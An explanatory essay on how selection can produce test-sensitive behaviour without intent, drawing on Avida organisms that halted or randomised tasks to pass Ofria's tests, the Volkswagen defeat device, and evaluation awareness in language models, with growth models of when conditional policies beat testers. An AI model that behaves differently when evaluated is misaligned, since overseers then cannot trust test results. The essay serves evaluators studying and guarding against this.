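# How selection can produce systems that behave differently when tested, without any intent to evade tests

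## What counts as behaving differently when tested, and what counts as intent

People test cars, drugs, animals and computer programs on the assumption that what they observe in the test will also happen elsewhere. That assumption fails when a system is test-sensitive, meaning that its behaviour differs depending on features that mark the situation as a test, whatever the cause. An engineer can build in test-sensitivity on purpose, but it can also arise unintentionally when some process keeps the variants that score well in tests and nothing measures what they do the rest of the time. Researchers have found it in simulated evolution and, more recently, in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

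In the best-known engineered case, Volkswagen and its sister brands Audi and Porsche installed software on certain diesel cars that detected an emissions test and switched the full emissions controls on only during the test. The cars met the standard in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides in normal driving, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Hardly anyone would say that the software meant to deceive the regulator. As the security technologist Bruce Schneier stresses in *When AIs Start Hacking* (2021), human engineers programmed an ordinary computer to cheat, so the intent was theirs. *When AI Becomes the Hacker* (2021) reports Schneier's larger worry, that an AI could find a way round a rule without people realising it. If an AI found such a way round emissions rules, the cars would behave just as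 Volkswagen's did without any engineer intending it.

### Policies, cues and selection

A policy is a rule that determines what a system does in each situation it may meet. It need not be written down, since the wiring of a nervous system or the numbers inside a neural network can embody it. A test is any occasion on which someone measures behaviour to judge a system or to choose between versions of it, and deployment is ordinary use outside tests and training. A cue is a feature of the input that is more common in tests than in deployment, or the reverse. For example, a car's wheels spin on a test stand while nobody turns the steering wheel. A conditional policy does one thing when the cue is present and another when it is absent. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) write in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* that tests of language models rest on the assumption that behaviour under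 test is informative about behaviour in deployment. Conditional policies threaten this assumption.

Selection is the broadest of these terms. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that evolution can happen wherever there is replication, variation and selection, whether in a computer or among living cells. In a computer, a researcher usually writes a fitness function, an automatic measure that decides which variants leave offspring. For a walking robot, it might be the distance covered before the robot falls over. More generally, any process counts as selection if it keeps or strengthens some variants because of measured results. Examples include adjusting a neural network step by step towards higher scores and a company choosing which version of a model to release. The system under selection doesn't need foresight for any of this to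 happen.

Selection can produce test-sensitivity only under three conditions. First, the system must receive some cue that differs between tests and deployment, because otherwise no rule could separate them. Second, the system's behaviour must depend on that cue. A steering-angle sensor, for example, makes no difference to engine software that never reads it. Third, the selection process must score behaviour differently in tests and deployment, or score it in only one of them.

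That last condition can be met in two ways, with different effects. If a process applies opposed standards to test and deployment, a system that switches its behaviour between them can outscore every system that does not, so selection builds the switch. If the process scores only the test, selection strengthens good behaviour when the cue is present and leaves behaviour elsewhere to depend on earlier behaviour, the resources a behaviour uses, or chance. Selection then neither favours nor corrects bad behaviour in deployment. The digital organisms that stopped replicating in a test chamber, a case in the collection by Lehman and colleagues, met all three conditions, though no engineer had arranged them.

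### Five things that are easy to confuse

A gap between test results and later behaviour is weak evidence of test-sensitivity, because simpler explanations often fit. The simplest is that the inputs differ. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) describes how test prompts for language models tend to be tidy and to ask for visible reasoning, full explanation and strict formatting, whereas users in production type short requests and expect a single number or a code patch. A model that writes three paragraphs in a test and one line for a user may simply be doing what each prompt asked, in which case the user could have got three paragraphs by asking for them.

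To get past this, an experimenter has to hold the task constant and vary only how much it resembles a test. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, turn the idea into a quantity that they call the safety validity gap:

SVG = |S(c₁) − S(c₂)|

S is a measure of safety, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, and c₁ and c₂ are two contexts that match in meaning but differ in how test-like they are. The content of the request therefore cannot explain a gap between them. The formula ignores the direction of the difference, so a model that is more careful under test can have the same gap as one that is less careful. A gap also does not imply that the model has any concept of a test. Nayan and colleagues point out that shallow formatting can shift behaviour even where the model has no reusable internal representation of the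 distinction between test-like and other contexts.

Memorised test items produce a different kind of gap. Many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) are public, and their questions and answers can end up in a model's training data. The model then scores better on those questions than on new ones of equal difficulty. This inflates the result, but the behaviour does not depend on being in a test, since a user who typed the same question would get the same memorised answer. However, memory can also help a model identify a test. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists recall of a known benchmark, such as the GSM8K set of school mathematics problems, among the ways models do this. New questions in the old format help to distinguish recalling an answer from recognising that a question belongs to a test, because the model has not memorised their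 answers but can still recognise the format.

A test can also happen to miss a fixed trait. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a game-playing program whose developers rewarded it for collecting a coin. The coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run right. It still runs right when the coin is elsewhere. Its policy never changed, but running right and seeking coins gave the same result in the training levels. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolutionary method for repairing software that had to fix a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the output was in order, and the "repaired" program returned an empty list every time, which the tests scored as not out of order. That program is equally useless in and out of the test, and it would exploit the loophole just as readily if no cue distinguished tests from ordinary use.

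With a selected conditional policy, the behaviour does depend on the cue, because of how past behaviour was scored. Biology has many examples. A laboratory mouse freezes at the smell of a predator even if neither it nor its parents ever met one, and even if the experimenter has supplied only the smell. It freezes because, over the history of the species, mice that froze avoided detection and survived more often, and it doesn't need to know this to do so.

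The remaining possibility is deliberate evasion, in which the system represents the test as a test and aims to mislead whoever runs it. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) defines deception about a proposition by three conditions: one agent intentionally causes another's decision, the other agent falsely believes the proposition, and the deceiver does not believe it. In a safety test, the decision might be to release a model and the proposition that the model is safe. Intention is the hard part of this definition to apply, while the rest is fairly easy.

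### A working criterion of intent

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to decide what counts as intent. Under its definition, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had the outcome been guaranteed under that action too. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she would not bother if they were sure to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He intended to get the money, because he would not have set the fire if he had been guaranteed the money anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still have set the fire if the car had been certain to be destroyed anyway.

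In symbols, let π be the policy that the agent follows, π̂ an alternative, U the agent's utility and O the outcome in question. In the simplest case, the agent intends O if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with O held at the value that π would give it]

The full definition also covers agents with several reasons. In that case, it holds a set of outcomes fixed and requires that no smaller set would do, which excludes side-effects such as the car. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) calls the definition "behavioral rather than mentalistic". This makes it attractive for machines, because it replaces a question about inner life with one about what the system would do if circumstances changed.

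As a working criterion for tests, a system acts with intent towards its tester if it represents the tester's response and would act differently if it expected another response. Volkswagen's engineers meet this criterion, because they would have written different software if they had expected regulators to measure exhaust on the open road. The software doesn't meet it, because it would have kept switching the emissions controls on and off whatever the regulators planned to do with the results. A selected conditional policy also doesn't meet it. If the tester began to favour the opposite behaviour, a different policy would probably spread after enough rounds of selection, but this adaptation happens in the population, or in the network over the course of training, while the individual system goes on responding to the cue.

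A system can behave differently when tested without deceiving anyone. A job applicant who dresses up for an interview would wear something else if no one were judging, but nobody ends up with an important false belief. A program can likewise adapt its work to what it expects a grader to reward, with no aim beyond the score. To evade a test deliberately, it must also aim to leave the tester with a false belief.

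Intent in this sense comes in degrees. Ward and colleagues also define it purely by behaviour: an observer fixes an outcome and watches whether the agent's policy changes. They prove that this version coincides with the one based on the agent's own beliefs and utility if the agent always chooses the best policy, whichever outcome is fixed, and switches policies only for a strict gain. Real systems meet these conditions to varying degrees, and the closer they come, the more appropriate it is to speak of intent. A system might fall short by tracking only one narrow feature of the tester's response, or by adjusting only to familiar kinds of change.

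Researchers in animal behaviour drew up a comparable scale in the 1980s. *Catch me if you can* (d'Isa, Parsons and colleagues, 2024) summarises the version by the behavioural scientist Robert Mitchell, which has four levels: a fixed misleading appearance, a fixed response to a stimulus, a behaviour taught by reward, and an act the animal performs in order to deceive. When gulls drum on the ground, earthworms come to the surface, just as they do to escape the vibrations of an approaching mole. The drumming is voluntary and misleads the worms, but the gull need only have learned that drumming brings food. Most disputes about language models concern the step from the third level to the fourth.

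Intent is hard to establish. D'Isa and colleagues filmed wild mice that hid beside the only entrance to a box until a pursuer had run past, then slipped out behind it. They argue for intent by ruling out other explanations. The box was man-made, so no instinct could have evolved for it. The first dodges came before any fights in the box, so the mice had not learned to dodge from being punished there. The timing also followed the pursuer's movements. Still, the researchers cannot exclude earlier learning in burrows, and they present intent as a hypothesis that observation can support but not prove.

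An experimenter can directly change the response a language model expects by telling it something new, and experiments designed to establish intent use this method. But the new information is itself an input, and may affect behaviour in other ways. Ward and colleagues give an example with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. It translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused once the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. A naive reading of the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More plausibly, the added sentence drew attention to what the text was, or shifted the balance from being helpful towards avoiding harm. Telling a model that its grader will approve of anything carries the same risk, since the mention of a grader may itself act as a cue.

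### How a language model is made

A language model is a large neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next token is. A token is a word or part of a word. Developers make the model in stages, and each stage selects for something different.

In pretraining, the network predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Developers turn it into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect example answers and train the model to imitate them. Preference optimisation, of which direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common form, uses pairs of answers to the same request, one chosen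 and one rejected, and makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the other.

Reinforcement learning doesn't use the example answers. The model writes its own attempts, a grader scores them, and training strengthens whatever preceded a high score. The grader may be a person, another model or a program that checks whether code runs. Because the score applies to the whole attempt, training also strengthens habits that nobody looked for if they appear in successful attempts. Developers vary and repeat these stages, and they usually don't release the intermediate versions. The Olmo 3 models are an exception, which let Heidari and colleagues study the base model and its successors one by one. A developer who tests several finished versions and releases the one that scores best is also selecting, even though this changes no weights.

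Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. A model generates this chain of thought token by token, just as it generates the answer, and uses it as input when generating the answer, so the reasoning can affect the answer. Researchers read it for clues to why a model acted as it did. It is an imperfect record, because a network can compute things it never writes down, and because reinforcement learning shapes the reasoning along with everything else the model produces before it is scored.

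Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish tests from deployment. It is verbalised when the model's reasoning or answer includes a statement that the model may be in a test. The term does not imply consciousness or test-sensitivity. A model may detect the difference and still act the same in both settings, even when its output mentions that a question looks like a test.

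## The digital organisms that stopped replicating during tests

Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, was trying to stop a population of computer programs from getting faster at copying themselves. Selection produced programs that got past his test by behaving differently when tested. He was using Avida, software for studying evolution that he began building in 1993 with the physicist Chris Adami and C. Titus Brown.

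### How Avida works

An Avida organism is a short program that can copy itself. Its genome is a sequence of instructions from a set of 26, and it runs on its own simulated processor, which can store a few numbers. As Ofria and Wilke explain in *Avida*, the program sets aside memory for an offspring, copies its own instructions there one at a time, and then splits off the copy as a new organism. The copy command sometimes writes a random instruction instead of the right one, with a probability that the experimenter chooses, and this produces a mutant. The world has a fixed number of cells, each with room for one organism, so once the world is full, every new organism replaces an existing one. Programs that copy themselves faster therefore crowd out the others, even though no one has written a fitness function to favor them.

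Organisms also receive numbers from their surroundings, each a string of 32 zeros and ones. Avida runs an organism's program faster if it outputs the correct result of certain logical operations, called tasks, on those numbers. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003), the easiest tasks doubled an organism's speed. The hardest, which is to report for each position whether two input strings match, multiplied it by 32. The ancestor of each population had 50 instructions and could only replicate, but 23 of 50 populations evolved the ability to perform the hardest task.

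Covert (2010), in *On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations*, gives the formula that Avida uses to estimate an organism's replication rate, which serves as its fitness:

f = M / G

Merit, M, sets how fast the processor runs, and G is the number of instructions the organism executes to produce one offspring. A mutation can speed up replication by adding a task, which raises M, or by shortening the copying routine, which lowers G.

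Avida checks only the output of a task, not how a program produced it. In an early version, the input strings had only 16 digits, and programs that guessed at random did well because guessing often took less time than working out the answer. The developers lengthened the strings to 32 digits. Ofria and Wilke use this example to warn that organisms will exploit any mistake in an experiment's design, and that some exploits will be harder to find.

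### What Ofria wanted to isolate

Ofria was studying how organisms evolve to cope with high mutation rates. When a genome picks up one or more mutations per generation, most offspring differ from their parent, so a program's success depends heavily on how well its mutants work. A slower program that tolerates changes can end up with more working descendants than a faster one that breaks when almost any instruction changes. Ofria, Wilke and others tested this prediction in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001), using 40 pairs of populations in which one member of each pair had evolved at four times the mutation rate of the other. Ofria and Wilke report that when slower but more robust strains competed with faster ones, the robust strain always won once the mutation rate was high enough.

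Robustness is hard to study in a population that is also getting faster. A lineage may do well because its genome tolerates mutations or because it has evolved a new task and runs twice as fast. Ofria wanted to separate the two, so he decided to block every increase in replication rate. Any remaining improvement would then have to come from robustness.

### The test environment and the first evolved response

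Lehman and colleagues report that Ofria then set Avida to pause at each mutation and run the mutant alone in a separate test environment to measure how quickly it copied itself. The system deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent and left the others in the population.

Under this rule, a mutant that did not replicate at all in the test could also stay. That must have looked harmless, because a program that really cannot replicate leaves no descendants and soon disappears.

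Replication rates stayed flat for a while, as Ofria expected, but then began to rise. He eventually found that the test environment supplied the same input numbers every time, while the numbers in the ordinary environment varied. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the test's numbers. They appeared not to replicate in the test, so the system let them through, and back in the population they replicated faster than their ancestors had.

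The organisms did not need to understand the test for this to happen. Suppose that a mutation gives a program a new task that doubles its speed. If the program performs the task on all inputs, the test detects the gain and the system deletes the mutant. But if the program happens to stop when it receives the test's numbers, the test detects no gain and the mutant spreads. Avida's instructions include comparisons between stored numbers, which allow a program's next step to depend on its input. A program would not need to match all 32 digits, because any calculation that gave one result for the test's numbers and usually a different result for others would be enough.

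This account would also explain the flat stretch before the rise. A mutation that stops replication only when an organism is given the test's numbers does almost no harm in the ordinary environment, so it could persist there by luck. Once a lineage carried the mutation, later gains in speed could accumulate because the test would not detect them. This is a reconstruction, and confirming it would require the genomes in the order they arose.

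The case closely fits the three conditions for selected test-sensitivity. The unchanging numbers were the cue, the programs' behaviour came to depend on them, and selection for speed differed between the two environments, since the test eliminated fast replicators while selection in the population favoured them. The next section calculates how strong that opposition must be before a conditional policy spreads.

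### Two repairs

Ofria first removed the cue by drawing the test environment's inputs from the same random distribution as those in the ordinary environment. An organism could then no longer tell the two environments apart by their inputs. This helped, but replication rates kept rising.

This time the organisms had evolved to randomize whether they performed the tasks that made them faster. Lehman and colleagues give the example of an organism that performs a task half the time. It has a 50% chance of skipping the task during the test, and if it does, it looks no faster than its parent and survives. Afterwards it performs the task about half the time and gains speed from it. Lehman and colleagues do not say where the randomness came from. The random inputs are a likely source, because Avida programs otherwise run almost entirely predictably, and a program could perform a task or skip it depending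 on whether its input had some property that half of all numbers share.

Testing organisms only once, when they mutate, is a weak safeguard against this kind of behaviour. Half the mutants die, but each survivor can found a lineage, and the system doesn't test its exact copies because they contain no new mutations.

Ofria finally solved the problem by removing the separate test. He tracked replication rates along each lineage in the living population and eliminated, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. An organism could now escape elimination only by replicating slowly in the population itself, so it lost the advantage of being fast. One lucky result no longer protected its descendants, because the measurement continued. Evaluators of AI systems can copy this approach only in part, for reasons covered with the methods for detecting test-sensitivity.

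### Why neither response required a representation of a tester

Speaking to the magazine Discover (2005), Ofria described the first response as though the organisms had made a decision: "If it was a test environment, they said, 'Let's play dead'". Lehman and colleagues also write of organisms "playing dead", comparing the test to a predator. The comparison is an apt description of what selection favoured, but it suggests that far more went on inside the programs than the behaviour required.

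In the test, an organism received only a set of numbers. The numbers contained no information about Ofria, his rule or the fate of fast mutants, and a program could halt in response to them without that information. The organisms also could not learn about the test from experience, because the system tested a mutant when its mutation occurred, and by default Avida clears the processor's memory each time an organism divides. The only lasting effect of earlier tests was on which genomes survived.

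The organisms also had no intent to evade the tests under the working criterion of intent. If Ofria had suddenly reversed his rule and begun deleting organisms that halted, the organisms then alive would still have halted on the same numbers and died. On Mitchell's four-level scale of animal deception, halting belongs on the second level, a fixed response to a stimulus.

Once the test inputs matched the ordinary ones, the organisms that performed tasks at random followed the same policy in the test and in the population, so they were not test-sensitive in the sense used here. The test still gave a misleading result, because it sampled a variable behaviour once and the system kept the organisms that happened to be slow that time. An observer who saw only that mutants were slow in the test and their descendants were fast in the population could easily have concluded that the organisms still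 recognised the test.

Another experiment in the same collection shows how selection can exploit an accidental pattern without producing any difference between test and ordinary behaviour. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune were evolving small neural networks to learn which objects were safe to eat. They presented each object several times and gave a reward or punishment when the network ate it. They chose again in each generation which objects were poisonous, so that the networks would have to learn the answers rather than inherit them. High-scoring networks evolved, but they had almost no internal connections and did not use most of their sensor input, including the input that identified the object.

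The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network could score perfectly by reversing its most recent result, refusing the next object after a reward and eating it after a punishment. The researchers fixed this by randomising the order. As in Ofria's experiment, they had accidentally left a regularity in the inputs, and the evolved systems used it in place of the ability under study. But Ofria's halting organisms behaved one way in the test and another way for the rest of their lives, whereas these networks followed a single rule that would have failed wherever food and poison came in an irregular order. In that respect, they resemble the program that ran right when its developers wanted it to seek the coin.

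### How good the evidence is

Nearly everything known about the episode comes from Ofria's recollection. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists for researchers in digital evolution. They received 90 submissions, chose 32 and made the contributors, including Ofria, co-authors. They describe the collection, published in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020, as fact-checked. But the account of Ofria's experiment doesn't include the number of runs, the mutation rate, a graph of replication rates or the genome of an organism that halted, so it is impossible to say whether halting evolved in every population or in one. The editors were also looking for surprising stories, so the collection cannot show how often such things happen.

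The account in Discover is useful because it dates from 13 years before the collection first appeared. In both accounts, Ofria tested each mutant, killed the improved ones, saw adaptation continue and traced it to the numbers he was supplying. He is the source for both, so the earlier one is not independent confirmation. In Discover, however, his aim was to stop adaptation altogether, and the article mentions neither robustness nor the two repairs. In that version the organisms also stopped processing numbers during the test, whereas in the later one they stopped replicating.

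An organism that skips its tasks loses the extra speed and looks about as fast as an ancestor without those tasks, while one that halts looks dead. Either would pass Ofria's test, but skipping tasks may be easier to evolve because it doesn't require changes to the copying routine. Examining a few surviving genomes would show which of the two happened.

The method itself is well documented. In O'Neill (2003), *Digital Evolution*, the biologist Richard Lenski describes Avida experiments that test each new mutation before it enters the population, then allow or block it depending on its effect on fitness. Covert ran experiments of this kind with 50 populations per treatment, using a simulated processor outside the population to classify each mutant. Blocking harmful mutations left populations less fit than unrestricted ones. *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones*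 (2013) attributes this to the loss of harmful mutations that would have made later useful ones possible.

These experiments resemble Ofria's but don't replicate it, because they reverse the incentive. Covert's system blocked mutants that looked worse than their parents, so a program that slowed down or halted in the test would have lost its chance to enter the population. A harmful mutation that got through by looking harmless would usually have died out anyway. Selection would therefore have done little to favor test-sensitivity, and its absence from Covert's results would not count against Ofria's story.

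No one appears to have published a replication of the original experiment, though it should not be hard to attempt one. Avida is free, and according to Ofria and Wilke, an ordinary desktop computer of the time could run a population of 10,000 for 20,000 generations a day, although Covert warns that testing every newborn slows it considerably. Until someone replicates the experiment, the episode is good evidence that a very simple system can evolve to behave differently under test, but it does not show how often that happens.

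## When selection favours a test-dependent policy

Ofria's organisms gained from replicating quickly in the population but risked deletion if they did so in the test. A small calculation, which uses invented numbers and is far simpler than Avida, shows when opposing pressures like these favour behaving differently in the test.

### An illustrative growth model

Suppose that a slow organism leaves one descendant per generation on average and a fast one leaves 1 + b. In each generation, a tester examines an organism with probability u and removes it if it shows its speed. A variant that is able to be fast can also slow down. It does so with probability h during a test, which counts as recognising the test, and with probability f in ordinary life, which counts as a false alarm. Its growth relative to the slow organisms is

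W = (1 + b(1 − f)) × (1 − u(1 − h))

The first factor is growth in ordinary life, where an organism loses the gain b with each false alarm. The second is the chance of surviving the tester, who removes an organism only if it fails to slow down during a test. A variant spreads among slow organisms if its W is above 1, and the variant with the highest W eventually takes over.

Let speed double an organism's growth (b = 1) and let the tester examine half the organisms in each generation (u = 0.5).

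| Policy | h | f | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 1 | 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Always fast | 0 | 0 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 |
| Slow at random, half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125 |
| Slow in response to a good cue | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 × 0.95 ≈ 1.81 |

The two fixed policies do equally well because testing cancels the whole benefit of speed. The conditional policy keeps most of that benefit and loses only 5% of its members to the tester. After ten generations, an organism with the conditional policy has about 370 times as many descendants as a slow organism. Even a poor cue helps, because W is 1.28 when h = 0.6 and f = 0.4.

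When tests are rare, however, the switch is a disadvantage. With u = 0.05, an organism that is always fast grows at 1.9, while one with the conditional policy grows at 1.89 because it loses more to false alarms than it saves by recognising tests. At this accuracy and with b = 1, the conditional policy outgrows the always-fast one only if the tester examines more than about 5.5% of organisms.

### Why removing the cue need not end the problem

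Ofria's first repair, which gave the test random inputs, made h equal to f. Let q be the probability of acting fast on any occasion, in a test or outside. The formula becomes

W = (1 + bq)(1 − uq) = 1 + (b − u)q − buq²

When q is small, the last term hardly matters, so an organism that is occasionally fast outgrows one that is always slow whenever b is greater than u. The best value of q is (b − u)/(2bu), which is one half in the worked case. At that value, an organism with no information about the test grows 12.5% faster than one that is always slow, which explains how replication rates could keep rising after the repair.

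Randomising is the best policy only when u is strictly between b/(1 + 2b) and b. At or below the lower limit, being fast all the time is best, and at or above the upper limit, staying slow is best. For b = 1, randomising is therefore best when the tester examines between a third of organisms and all of them. For a gain of only 10%, the range shrinks to between 8.3% and 10%, and randomising beats the better fixed policy by at most about 0.2%. Randomising thus matters mainly when the gains are large, as they can be in Avida.

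The growth model also has a fixed ceiling, since the tester removes anything faster than the original slow organisms, however long its lineage has been fast. Ofria instead compared each mutant with its parent. If the parent's rate meant its rate in the population, a gain that passed one test became the standard for the next generation, and only a further gain risked removal. Suppose a randomising mutant passes its single test half the time, and its lineage then multiplies by 1.5 each generation. Its expected number of descendants after n generations is 0.5 × 1.5ⁿ, or almost 29 after ten generations, compared with about 3 under the fixed ceiling. Later gains could build on the first in the same way, so the growth model probably understates how well randomising worked in Avida.

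### What biologists know about imperfect cues

Many plants and animals develop into different forms depending on their surroundings. In *The Evolutionary Maintenance of Alternative Phenotypes*, Moran (1992) distinguishes the cues that trigger a form from the selective agents that determine which form does better. Ofria's first repair removed the cue but kept the selective agent, his deletion rule, so organisms whose speed went undetected still had an advantage.

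Moran also distinguishes variation in space from variation in time. Where conditions differ only from place to place, a switch usually persists only if it responds to cues that match form to environment. Where they differ over time, selection can favour producing several forms even without a useful cue. *When Unreliable Cues Are Good Enough* (Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2013) illustrates this with desert plants that live for a year. If every seed germinated, one drought could end the lineage. When drought kills every seedling and strikes in 20% of years, the lineage does best if about 80% of seeds germinate each year and the rest stay dormant, a strategy biologists call bet hedging.

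Random slowing helps in the growth model for a different reason, which is that each organism chooses its speed again after the test. If each organism instead kept one speed for life, as a seed either germinates or doesn't, any mixture of fast and slow would average exactly 1 in the worked case. The tester examines individuals independently, so a lineage never faces a year in which every fast member dies. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues explain that bet hedging has no advantage under such conditions.

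A randomiser can get its randomness from its surroundings. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues consider a desert where a good germination season makes drought less likely, so the best plan is for 80% of seeds to germinate in a good season and 40% in a poor one. Rain falls in patches. If 80% of seeds get good rain in a good season and 40% do in a poor one, the population can hit both targets by having each seed germinate only if it gets good rain. The seeds' responses to local differences in rain supply the randomness, as random inputs may have done in Avida.

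Some errors do more harm than others. *Assessment and the regulation of adaptive phenotypic plasticity* (Hill, Pfennig and Pfennig, 2024) applies signal detection theory, which treats the response to a cue as a threshold. A low threshold catches more real cases but produces more false alarms, and evolution should move the threshold to reduce the more harmful mistake. An animal that misses a predator usually loses more than one that defends itself against nothing, so its defences should be easy to trigger. In the growth model with b = 1 and u = 0.5, starting from the conditional policy in the table, a small rise in missed tests does as much harm as an equal rise in false alarms. If the tester examines 90% of organisms, missed tests do almost twice as much harm, and selection should favour a variant that slows down at anything resembling a test. Such a variant would often be slow outside tests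 too, which would narrow the difference an observer could measure.

How reliable a cue must be before selection favours responding to it also depends on whether relatives make their mistakes together. Draghi (2023), in *Bet-hedging via dispersal aids the evolution of plastic responses to unreliable cues*, models two equally common environments whose ideal trait values are +1 and −1. A generalist at 0 is always one unit from the ideal. An organism that switches fully is at the ideal when its cue is right and two units away when it is wrong. Because the loss in log fitness is proportional to the square of the distance, the generalist's average loss is proportional to 1 and the switcher's to 4(1 − r), where r is the cue's reliability. The switcher therefore does better only if r exceeds 0.75. This threshold applies when a wrong cue misleads a whole generation at once. When individuals err separately,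 earlier work that Draghi cites puts the threshold at 0.5.

The high threshold could stop a switch from evolving at all, since early versions tend to use poor cues. Draghi finds that this is less of an obstacle if the response can vary continuously. The best size of response is then 2(r − ½), so any cue that is right more than half the time makes at least a small response worthwhile, and evolution can improve the cue and enlarge the response together.

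Sensing may itself reduce fitness. Draghi shows that if this loss rises with the cue's reliability, the early steps towards a switch can be harmful even when the finished switch would be a clear benefit. The size of such losses in nature is uncertain. *Characterization, costs, cues and future perspectives of phenotypic plasticity* suggests that the burden of carrying unused genes and sensory machinery is often negligible, citing a study of more than 900 genes in water fleas that found no extra burden in the more flexible types. In the worked case, the conditional policy could lose 37% of its growth to sensing and still beat random slowing. Delay can be a problem even where sensing does no harm. *Plastic inducible morphologies are not always adaptive* (1996) reports that a switch can be a disadvantage if the response comes too late relative to changes in the environment, though this is hardly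 a problem for a computer program that halts when it reads a number.

### What changes under gradient training

A developer who trains a neural network doesn't usually breed a population and delete the failures. There is one network, which makes many attempts, and the training procedure adjusts its weights after each batch of them. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the adjustment after an attempt y at a prompt x is

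Δθ = η (R − R̄) ∇ log π(y | x)

Here θ stands for the weights, η for the step size, R for the attempt's score and R̄ for the average score. Moving the weights in the direction of the last term makes that attempt more likely. The update therefore makes attempts more likely if they score above average and less likely if they score below it.

The score enters the formula only as a multiplier. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay by the AI researcher Alex Turner, concludes from this that reward "chisels cognitive grooves" into a network rather than giving it a goal. Reward for picking up rubbish, for example, strengthens the internal routines that recognised the rubbish, moved towards it and put it away. The pseudonymous writer Gwern disagrees, and *When is reward ever the optimization target* summarises the objection that, for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms,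 reward is what the system optimises. The two sides differ over what a trained network ends up pursuing, which matters for telling habits from strategies, but a conditional policy can arise on either view. If a routine that responds to a cue contributes to high-scoring attempts, training strengthens it. Researchers have begun to work out mathematically which traits spread in this way.

Gradient training makes small, continuous changes, so it resembles Draghi's continuous case more than his all-or-nothing one. A network can start out depending slightly on a weak cue and come to depend on it more over thousands of updates, so a complete switch doesn't have to appear by luck. The analogy is loose because Draghi's result concerns survival across generations, but it suggests that crude early cues hinder networks less than they hinder organisms.

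The largest difference concerns b. In Avida the population itself rewarded speed, all the time, whether or not Ofria was measuring. A language model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, so nothing that it does in deployment strengthens or weakens the behaviour there, unless the developer later trains on records of that use. Setting b to zero in the growth model leaves

W = 1 − u(1 − h)

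The score no longer depends on the false-alarm rate f. A policy that behaves well everywhere and one that behaves well only when tested both score 1, so selection favours neither. The demands of test and deployment can still conflict in training if developers score different kinds of prompt by different standards.

A gap between tested and untested behaviour can develop even without such opposition. Suppose a simple network's probability of giving a careful answer is the logistic function of a + cx, where x is 1 if a test cue is present and 0 if it is absent. At first a and c are both zero, so the network is careful half the time, with or without the cue. Training then scores only prompts with the cue, and rewards care. On those prompts a and c contribute equally to the sum, so each update raises them equally. When the sum reaches 4, a and c are both 2, and the network is careful 98% of the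 time with the cue and 88% of the time without it. Training has made the network more careful in both settings but also sensitive to the test cue, even though it never rewarded carelessness.

### Selected differences and differences that selection fails to remove

The gap in this example is unconstrained, because training neither rewarded nor corrected it. A selected difference would arise if training also scored prompts without the cue and rewarded careless answers to them, perhaps because they were faster. Training would then lower a and raise c until the network was careful only when the cue was present. Comparing tests with deployment would reveal a gap in either case, but the two gaps have different causes and need different remedies.

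Biologists face the same ambiguity when a species loses an ability. *The Origins of Specialization* (Cooper, 2014) sets out two explanations. A mutation that helps in the current environment may do harm in others, so selection drives the loss. Or the ability may go unused, so selection doesn't remove the mutations that damage it. Lenski's long experiment with *E. coli* bacteria offered a way to tell these apart. Twelve populations had lived for 50,000 generations with glucose as almost their only usable food, and researchers could test how well they still grew on other foods. Rapid losses shared by most populations would point to selection, while losses concentrated in populations with high mutation rates would point to mutations accumulating in unused abilities.

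Early results favoured selection, since measurements of respiration showed quick losses across the populations. Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, found that respiration was a poor measure, because it had declined even on glucose, where the bacteria were known to have improved. When they measured growth directly, they found 165 gains and 99 losses on the various foods after 20,000 generations. By 50,000 generations there were 167 losses and 119 gains, but populations with ordinary mutation rates still had more gains than losses. The decline was concentrated in populations whose DNA repair had failed, which can raise mutation rates about a hundredfold. Most of the specialisation had come from mutations accumulating in the absence of selection, though Cooper concludes that both processes played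 a part.

Abilities can last a long time after selection for them stops. *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours* explains that a behaviour is more likely to shrink or vanish when selection acts against it than when selection merely stops. In arthropods that have given up sex, for example, female sexual traits seem to have declined more than male ones, probably because they still reduce females' fitness, while there are hardly any males for selection to act on. But even a harmless trait can decay. In the simulations of *Phenotypic plasticity explains apparent reverse evolution of fat synthesis in parasitic wasps*, a genetic switch with no fitness penalty decayed rapidly once the wasps met only one environment, because mutations accumulated in it.

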